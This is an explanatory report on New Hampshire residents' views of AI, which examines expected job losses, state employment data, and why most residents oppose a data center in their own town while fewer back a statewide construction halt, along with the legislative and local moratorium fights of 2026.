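In Pew Research Center's June survey, 73% of adults under 30 expected fewer jobs, about the same as those aged 30 to 49 (74%) and 50 to 64 (72%), so the survey doesn't confirm that young people are the most pessimistic about jobs. Only people 65 and older were less pessimistic, at 63%. However, young adults' views had changed the most since 2024, when 61% of them expected fewer jobs.

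### What has happened to jobs in New Hampshire?

The Granite State Poll measures expectations, so the 72% is a share of residents, not the probability that jobs will disappear or the share of jobs at risk. Expectations can change much faster than employment. Pessimism about jobs rose by 14 points in Quinnipiac's polls in less than a year, while national employment hardly changed.

The New Hampshire Fiscal Policy Institute reported on 31 August 2026 that available data did not show a large effect of AI on employment in the state. The unemployment rate fell from 3.2% in December 2025 to 2.8% in July 2026, and a monthly survey of employers showed 1.1% more jobs in July than in January.

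But a fuller count, based mostly on employers' unemployment insurance records, shows that employment fell by 1.2%, or about 8,200 jobs, to 675,000 in the year to March 2026 (U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, *County Employment and Wages in New Hampshire*, 2026). That count ends before most of the growth shown in the monthly survey, whose recent figures are preliminary.

State officials have mostly pointed to causes other than AI for the recent job losses. In NHPR's *Fewer people are working in New Hampshire* (2026), Greg David of the state's Economic and Labor Market Information Bureau cited federal layoffs, a state hiring freeze and job cuts at the University of New Hampshire. Retail, wholesale trade and manufacturing also shrank. But the bureau's head, Brian Gottlob, told NHPR (2026) in January that AI was contributing to a significant "mismatch" between the skills employers wanted and those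 workers had.

If AI is already reducing employment, the first sign may be less hiring rather than more layoffs. The New Hampshire Fiscal Policy Institute found that new unemployment claims rose only modestly in 2025, while the number of weeks of benefits people claimed rose by 15.7% in the first seven months. That number rose another 6% in the same months of 2026. People who lost jobs were apparently taking longer to find new ones. AI could cause this, but so could employers' uncertainty about the economy.

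Entry-level jobs may be the most vulnerable. National studies cited by the New Hampshire Fiscal Policy Institute found that employment fell among early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, while older workers in the same occupations fared better. In New Hampshire, the number of people aged 20 to 34 who were working or looking for work fell in the year to June 2026. High housing and child care costs could also be driving young workers away, and no state study separates their effects from those of AI.

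The institute also cited an analysis by New Hampshire Employment Security, the state labor agency, which listed receptionists, office clerks, secretaries, administrative assistants and payroll clerks among the occupations AI could affect most. The agency had already projected that these occupations would shrink between 2022 and 2032, so AI would not necessarily be the cause of a decline. In a 2024 report, written before AI became much more capable, the agency said that fears of entire occupations disappearing "may be overstated". It instead expected the duties of software developers and computer support staff to change substantially.

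The effects may also reach New Hampshire later than other states. Companies with fewer than 20 employees produced 79% of the state's net job growth in 2025, but nationally, large companies are the most likely to use AI. In the Census Bureau data the institute used, 37% of companies with at least 250 employees used AI regularly, about twice the share for all businesses.

Current employment figures are a weak guide to the next ten years. If AI did remove one New Hampshire job in five by 2036, as in the example above, the state would lose about 135,000 jobs, an average of 13,500 a year. That is more than the recent loss of 8,200 jobs from all causes. But the losses could come unevenly, and new jobs elsewhere in the economy could hide them at first.

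## Why do most residents oppose a data center in their town?

In May 2026, two-thirds of New Hampshire residents said they would oppose a data center in their own town, and about one in five said they would support one, according to NHPR. A data center is a building full of networked computers that may run AI systems and can use large amounts of electricity and water. The poll did not include a question about people's reasons. At public meetings around the same time, opponents mostly talked about water, electricity bills and noise, though some also objected to AI itself.

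### A local center and a statewide halt

The Survey Center also asked about halting the construction of AI data centers throughout New Hampshire. Opinion on that was much less one-sided.

| Question | Against building | In favor of building | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A data center in your own town or city | About 67% would oppose it | About 20% would support it | About 13% |
| A halt to new construction in the state | 45% support the halt | 34% oppose the halt | About 21% |

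The halt's 11-point lead is larger than the lead's margin of error, which is about seven points after weighting. But the 45% who support the halt are a plurality, the largest share but less than half, and the top of that figure's margin of error is only 49%. The UNH Survey Center used the word "plurality" in its abstract. The Pulse of NH reported that "the majority" opposed building a data center in the state and gave 45% as the figure, apparently merging the two questions.

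Since 67% of residents would oppose a data center in their town and 45% support a halt, at least 22% would oppose a local center without supporting a halt. Another 34% oppose a halt, but only about 20% of residents would support a local center, so at least about 14% oppose a halt without supporting a center in their town.

Residents can consistently oppose a data center in their town without supporting a statewide halt. Noise and heavy water use mainly affect people who live nearby, so someone may object to a center next door but not to one 50 miles away. Others may think that each town should decide for itself, or that the state shouldn't ban a whole type of business. Someone could also support both a local center and a halt, for example if their town has a suitable industrial site but the state has no rules yet.

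A large data center anywhere on the New England grid could raise electricity bills across the region, so people who worry mainly about their bills have almost as much reason to support a statewide halt as to oppose a local center. The gap between opposition to a local center and support for a statewide halt suggests that many residents were thinking about local effects, or about who should make the decision.

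The question's wording may also have affected the responses. NHPR called the proposal both a "halt" and a "pause", while the Center's abstract refers to "stopping" construction. The exact question is unavailable, so it is unclear whether it mentioned a time limit. A one-year pause would probably attract more support than a permanent ban.

### Which groups are most opposed?

About half of Democrats and 41% of Republicans supported a halt. The parties may not differ on this, because the margin of error for that nine-point gap would also be about nine points after weighting if each party's supporters made up two-fifths of the sample. Party figures for the question about a local center are unavailable.

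According to NHPR, the people most likely to oppose data centers were those under 50, women, self-described socialists, and residents of the North Country, the Seacoast and the Connecticut Valley. Conservatives and people 65 and older were the most likely to support them. NHPR gave no percentages for these groups and didn't specify which of the two questions the results came from.

The regional results are the least certain, because some regions probably had only a little over 100 respondents. Even so, a single local dispute can't easily explain the list. Nottingham, where residents were fighting a proposed data center that month, is fairly close to the Seacoast, but the North Country is in the far north of the state and the Connecticut Valley runs along the Vermont border.

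### The months before the survey

Lawmakers had already rejected a halt. House Bill 1265 would have banned new data centers for one year and created a committee to study their environmental impact, according to Citizens Count's *Impose moratorium on new data centers* (2026). FastDemocracy's *prohibiting the construction of data centers in the state* shows that a House committee voted 15-0 on 18 February to recommend killing the bill, and the full House killed it by voice vote on 11 March. The page also lists remote testimony, and all but one of the people who gave it supported the bill. The committee's vote was unanimous, although NHPR wrote that the legislature "could not reach consensus" on a halt.

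Also in March, voters in Canterbury, a town of just over 2,000 people, changed their zoning rules to ban data centers before any developer had proposed one. NHPR reported before the vote that members of the planning board had wanted the town to act in advance.

In April, Maine's legislature voted 79-62 in the House and 21-13 in the Senate to pause approvals until October 2027 for data centers needing more than 20 megawatts of power (Sorace, 2026). Rayno writes in *State Bites the Bullet on Data Centers* that Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill under pressure from the town of Jay, where a developer planned a center.

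Senator Debra Altschiller, a Democrat, wrote New Hampshire's other main bill, Senate Bill 439, to set pollution and appearance standards for data centers and confirm that towns could regulate them further. Republicans rewrote it to stop towns from making rules specifically for data centers and to allow the centers "by right" on commercial and industrial land. A House committee approved that version 11-9 along party lines on 5 May.

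On 14 May the full House voted 304-11 to table, or set aside, the bill, according to *House sets ‘by right’ data center zoning bill aside in decisive vote* (Rains, 2026). It was the last day for the House to act on Senate bills, so the vote effectively killed it. The tally is a poor measure of how lawmakers felt about data centers, because Representative Keith Ammon, who had co-written the Republican version, made the motion himself and nobody debated it. The outcome left towns' powers unchanged.

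Governor Kelly Ayotte, a Republican, also opposed large data centers that week. Rayno reported that she told the television station WMUR they could "skyrocket energy costs".

The Nottingham dispute began about the same time. Tom Moulton, a businessman from Hampton, had signed a preliminary application on 29 April for a data center at his business park in Nottingham. The news site InDepthNH drew attention to it on 20 May. More than 25,000 people signed an online petition against it, according to NHPR's *As Nottingham continues to address backlash to data center proposal* (2026). Nottingham is a small town, so most of them probably lived elsewhere. Moulton withdrew the plan on 27 May, hours before he was due to discuss it with the planning board. Protesters gathered anyway, and dozens of people spoke against data centers at the meeting.

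The legislature held all its votes before the survey, but the protest may have happened afterward. If the survey ran at about the same time as the Center's Maine poll of 21 to 25 May, people answered it while news of the Nottingham plan was spreading, but mostly before Moulton withdrew the plan.

That news may have increased opposition, but probably not by much. The UNH Survey Center found almost the same results in Maine that month, where nearly two-thirds opposed a local center and a plurality supported a halt. The national result is also similar. About two-thirds of the 3,200 Americans surveyed for the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* opposed a local data center to support AI.

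### Water, electricity and noise

The disputes in Nottingham and Bow are the best evidence of why New Hampshire residents oppose data centers in their towns. They can't show how common each reason is, because people who attend planning board meetings usually have stronger opinions than their neighbors.

People in Nottingham raised water more often than any other environmental concern, according to Valley News (2026). Data centers use water for cooling, and almost everyone there depends on a private well. Resident Rudy Pavlesich said neighbors had already had to drill deeper to reach water. Representative Scott Bryer, a Republican, pointed to a consultant's 2004 report on a bottling plant planned for the same location. The consultant had concluded that pumping more than 300,000 gallons a day would be unsustainable. Moulton's center might have needed much less, but he had no client and had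 not settled on a design.

Representative Paul Tudor, another Republican and a former General Electric engineer, worried about pollution as well as supply. Tudor said cooling water would contain chemicals to prevent corrosion and bacteria, and that even systems designed to reuse water would release some of it.

Residents also feared higher electricity bills, which fits the poll's finding that people expected AI to make utilities more expensive. Ayotte later said that the head of ISO New England, which runs the regional grid, had told her the region could "only maybe get one" data center, and not a massive one, without raising prices. Rayno estimated that New England had 300 to 400 megawatts to spare, about as much as one large center uses, before consumers would pay more.

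Rayno cited a report in which Monitoring Analytics attributed most of a 75% jump in wholesale electricity prices in early 2026 to growing demand from data centers. The report covered PJM, a grid that serves an area from Illinois to Virginia. New England's grid has different power plants and far less data center construction, so the size of any price increase there would depend on the project and on who paid for new capacity.

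Noise was another common complaint. WSHU's *Nottingham residents say they don’t want a data center in town* (2026) reports that people at a meeting on 3 June also mentioned light pollution, property values and the strain on emergency services. New Hampshire then had about ten small data centers and none of the huge "hyperscale" ones that companies prefer for AI. Few residents had lived near a large center, so most based their opinions on what they had read or heard about other places.

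A national survey suggests that electricity prices may matter less than these debates imply. In November 2025, the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how various large facilities would affect their area. *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (Axios, 2026) reports that about two-thirds expected a data center to raise electricity prices, but quality of life was twice as important as prices in explaining whether people supported one. Harvard University's Salata Institute noted that "quality of life" can include noise, traffic, jobs, pollution and appearance, so the finding covers several of the complaints made in Nottingham.

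### The case for data centers

One of supporters' three main arguments in New Hampshire was tax revenue, especially in Bow, where the owner of a closed coal-fired power plant requested a study of electricity supply for a possible hyperscale center. *Tax relief or environmental threat?* (Gopalakrishnan, 2026) described a town divided between people who hoped for lower taxes and people who feared environmental damage. No one could estimate the revenue or the damage without a size or design for the center.

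The second argument was about predictable rules and landowners' rights. Representative Diane Pauer, a Republican who co-wrote the changes to Senate Bill 439, said the state should not regulate data centers differently from other industries. The amended bill would have let owners of industrial land build a data center under the same rules as any other permitted business. Towns could still have applied general rules, such as those on noise, as long as they applied them to everyone. Critics replied that data centers need unusual amounts of power and water. Altschiller called them "something brand new" and said the state could not treat them like ordinary manufacturing.

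Senator Howard Pearl, a Republican who represents Nottingham, said New Hampshire should be open to large AI data centers if developers also invested in power generation, storage or transmission, so that other customers would not have to subsidize them. Such investment would address the concern about bills, but not those about wells or noise.

Moulton called opponents' concerns about noise, water, air and the environment "valid" and promised more research. He withdrew the application in a way that lets him resubmit it.

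### What happened after the poll

Political support for a halt grew over the summer. Cinde Warmington, a Democratic candidate for governor, called for a temporary statewide moratorium on data centers in a speech in Nottingham. Her campaign's *As Cinde Warmington Demands a Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Ayotte Falls Short* (2026), published on 1 June, accused Ayotte of offering only "lip service". On 20 August, Ayotte said she would also support a moratorium because data centers did not make sense for the state "in terms of energy, environment or location", according to the Portsmouth Herald's *Ayotte says she now supports a moratorium on data centers* (2026).

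The Bow study became public about ten days later. On 2 September, Ayotte said she would oppose a center there even if the town wanted one, as WSHU's *Ayotte opposes potential Bow data center, plans to propose statewide moratorium* (2026) reported. By mid-September, leaders of both parties were planning some kind of halt.

| Who | Announced in 2026 | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Cinde Warmington, Democratic candidate for governor | By 1 June | Temporary statewide moratorium until safeguards are in place |
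| Governor Kelly Ayotte, Republican, running for re-election | 20 August and 2 September | Moratorium lasting "a period of years", through a budget that would take effect in July 2027 at the earliest |
| Democratic legislators | 2 September | 24-month moratorium, through a bill in the 2027 session |
| Senate President Sharon Carson, Republican | 17 September | Legislation to protect taxpayers from the costs of data centers |

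*In policy shift, Republicans say they’ll pursue a moratorium* (Matherly, 2026) described Carson's announcement as a change of policy. Republicans elsewhere were also changing their positions. In Wisconsin, the campaign of Tom Tiffany, a Republican running for governor, nicknamed his opponent "Data Center David" for having supported the industry, according to Semafor's *Republicans scramble to remake their stance on data centers*.

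Without waiting for the state, Nottingham's planning board unanimously backed a 12-month moratorium on data center construction on 1 July (Dario, 2026, *Nottingham's 12-month moratorium on data center construction heads to a town vote*). Residents approved it on 8 September by 1,335 votes to 143, or 90% in favor (WSHU, 2026, *Nottingham voters overwhelmingly approve moratorium on data centers*). The pause gives the town time to consider a permanent ban. Denise and Jim Metcalf, who said they vote for opposite parties, both voted for the moratorium.

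The 90% isn't directly comparable to the poll's 45%. Nottingham's voters were deciding about their own town after a real proposal, so their choice was closer to the poll's question about a local center. People who felt strongly were also more likely to vote.

In Bow, the advocacy group Protect New Hampshire from Data Centers gave the planning board a petition on 5 November asking for a town vote on a moratorium. The group said more than 800 Bow voters had signed it (Williams, 2026, *Bow residents push for town vote on data center moratorium*). The board's response is unavailable.

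In May, the Survey Center found that 57% of New Hampshire residents who took a side supported a statewide halt. Support may have grown since then, but no later poll of the state is available. Polls in other states found more support. In August, 67% of registered voters in Wisconsin, including 53% of Republicans, favored a one-year ban and 33% opposed it, according to WisBusiness' *Poll finds two-thirds of voters favor one-year ban on data center construction* (2026). About two-thirds of Vermonters supported a statewide ban on large data centers in a poll reported on 2 October by Giles (2026), in *Roughly two-thirds of Vermonters support a statewide ban on large data centers*. Some of the difference could be due to wording, since the Wisconsin question specified one year and the Vermont question covered only large centers.

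### Is this opposition to AI?

People oppose data centers partly because they oppose AI, but national surveys suggest that other concerns matter more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that the share of Americans who oppose new data centers in their area rose from 49% in February and March 2026 to 61% in June and July. Support fell from 21% to 14%, and the share choosing neither fell from about 30% to 25%. Expectations of AI's effect on the country hardly changed over the same months, so growing pessimism about AI can't explain the 12-point rise in opposition.

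The two opinions also vary differently between groups. Americans who never use AI were 25 points more likely than heavy users to expect it to harm the country, but the two groups opposed a local data center at similar rates (64% and 60%, a difference that could easily be chance). Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations of AI, yet 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans opposed a local center. Because only 39% of Americans expected AI to harm the country, at least 22% opposed a local center without expecting that harm.

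The same calculation is less informative for New Hampshire. About 64% of residents had a negative outlook and 67% would oppose a local data center, so anywhere from about 31% to 64% could hold both views. But two-thirds of residents use AI in their personal lives, so at least a third both use it and would oppose a data center in their town.

Other evidence points to a closer link between views of AI and opposition to data centers. Nationally, people under 30 were the most pessimistic about AI and the most opposed to local data centers (70%). New Hampshire's young adults were also the most pessimistic about AI, and people under 50 were among those most opposed to data centers. *Texans’ Opposition to Data Centers Aligns with Their Ambivalence Toward AI* (Henson, 2026) found a connection between the two in a June poll of Texas. Annenberg's comparison of AI users and non-users doesn't rule out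 this link, because how often people use AI is only a rough guide to what they think of it.

Some of the Nottingham protesters brought up AI when explaining their opposition to the data center. Adam Whittier of Manchester raised concerns about the environment and electricity prices, and said people needed "more frank discussions about AI" before anyone built data centers. Christine Dellas of Raymond said the center would mainly support AI, "which I’m not sure why we need".

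AI itself does not seem to be the main objection. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported in October that support for statewide moratoriums softened when AI companies committed to pay for related electricity costs and reduce local environmental damage. The November 2025 YouGov survey also suggests that people judge data centers much like other industrial projects. In that survey, 40% of Americans supported a data center in their area and 32% opposed one, which made data centers less popular than car factories and warehouses but more popular than petrochemical plants.

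The Survey Center could test the role of AI by asking a random half of its sample about an "AI data center" and the other half about a "data center" with the same size, water use and power demand. If opposition were clearly higher in the first group, the difference would show how much mentioning AI adds.
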